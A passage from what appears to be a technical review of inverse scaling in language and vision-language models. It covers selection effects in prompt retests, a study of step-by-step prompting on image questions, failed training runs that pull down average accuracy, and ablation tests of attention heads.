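Selection could contribute to the reversals, because large models are usually better at these benchmarks and should move ahead again without the bad luck. The reversals also come from only 13 problems in GSM8K and 11 in MMLU-STEM.

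The calculation does not prove that selection explains the result. Real models tend to fail on the same problems, so their errors are not independent. Two of the four large models in the retest, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, were also not among the models Hakim used to select the problems. But Hakim chose these four partly because they seemed especially prone to overlong answers, and acknowledges that the measured benefit is therefore an upper bound.

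Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, does not remove the selection effect. The same prompt always gives the same answer, so an unlucky failure repeats under the usual prompt and can disappear when the wording changes. A better test would choose the problems using one prompt, then compare a brief prompt with a neutral rewording of the usual one. The neutral rewording would show how much scores recover without a limit on length. Testing brevity on all 1,485 problems would avoid the selection.

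### Step-by-step reasoning in vision-language models

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models from four families on questions about images. They compared pairs of models within each family on narrow categories of question, such as organic chemistry. They counted a comparison as inverse scaling when the category had at least 20 questions and the smaller model answered at least five more correctly than the larger one. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%.

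Chance could produce some of these cases too. If two equally good models disagree on 20 questions, the smaller one will be at least five ahead about 13% of the time. Saxena and colleagues describe their significance tests as exploratory because they selected the cases from the same data. But some gaps are too large to dismiss as chance. On 150 jigsaw questions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 84%, 22 points more than the 32-billion-parameter version. It still led when the researchers reordered the answer options.

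They then told both models in each of the 375 cases to reason step by step. The gap still met the threshold in 96 cases and reversed in 101. The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero. The larger models now correctly answered 43.5% of the questions that only the smaller ones had got right before, but the lead also narrowed partly because the smaller models got worse, which happened in 251 cases.

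As in the brevity study, some of the leads would probably have shrunk under any new prompt, so the cases that persisted are more informative. On BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception that includes the jigsaw questions, 42.1% of cases persisted, compared with 7.6% on the test questions of MMMU, a benchmark of university-level subjects. Hasty answers may therefore explain many of the errors on academic questions but fewer of those on perception. Models in the same family can also differ in their vision encoder, the part that processes the image, so the larger model may receive worse information about the picture. In that case, its language layers would contain no harmful mechanism to remove.

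### A falling average with improving runs

Average performance can also fall as models get larger because fewer training runs succeed. Suppose 80% of a small model's runs learn a task and average 90% accuracy, while the rest average 10%. The overall average is 74%. If only 50% of a larger model's runs learn the task, and these average 95% while the rest still average 10%, the average falls to 52.5% even though the successful runs have improved.

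Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they widened the models in their counting task. Average accuracy fell and then rose again, while the average among runs that scored at least 50% kept rising.

The declines in the prize tasks come from single runs of large models, so a lower chance that any given run succeeds could also explain some of them. If so, comparing successful and failing runs of the larger size would be more informative than comparing models of different sizes.

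### Testing for a harmful mechanism by removing it

A higher score after ablation is not enough to show that a mechanism causes inverse scaling. On two-option questions, a model that consistently gives wrong answers will improve to 50% if the ablation damages it so badly that it can only guess.

Under the formula for distractor tasks, the medium-sized model with t = 0.05 and d = 0.55 scores 25%. If ablation makes the model guess on the questions where it was doing the distractor task, accuracy rises to 52.5%. The ablation has then removed the source of the error but revealed no hidden ability. If the model does the real task on those questions instead, accuracy rises to 80%. Only this second result shows that the distractor mechanism was overriding a working one.

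The usual controls (held-out questions and random heads) apply here too. Correct answers should also be spread evenly across the options, so that a preference for one letter is not mistaken for success.

The heads explain the trend with size only if removing them helps the large model more than the small one. Strengthening the corresponding heads in the small model should then produce the large model's error. On the beagle question, the small model should start to answer "dog", regardless of where that option appears in the list.

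Even then, the mechanism may be harmful only on some tasks. *Overthinking the Truth* treats copying false labels as an error, but the same behaviour is correct when a user deliberately gives familiar labels new meanings. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) warns that zeroing the heads that respond to false examples could damage useful abilities, because related heads help models decode ciphers and add numbers in base 8. A removal test should therefore include tasks in which following unusual examples is correct.
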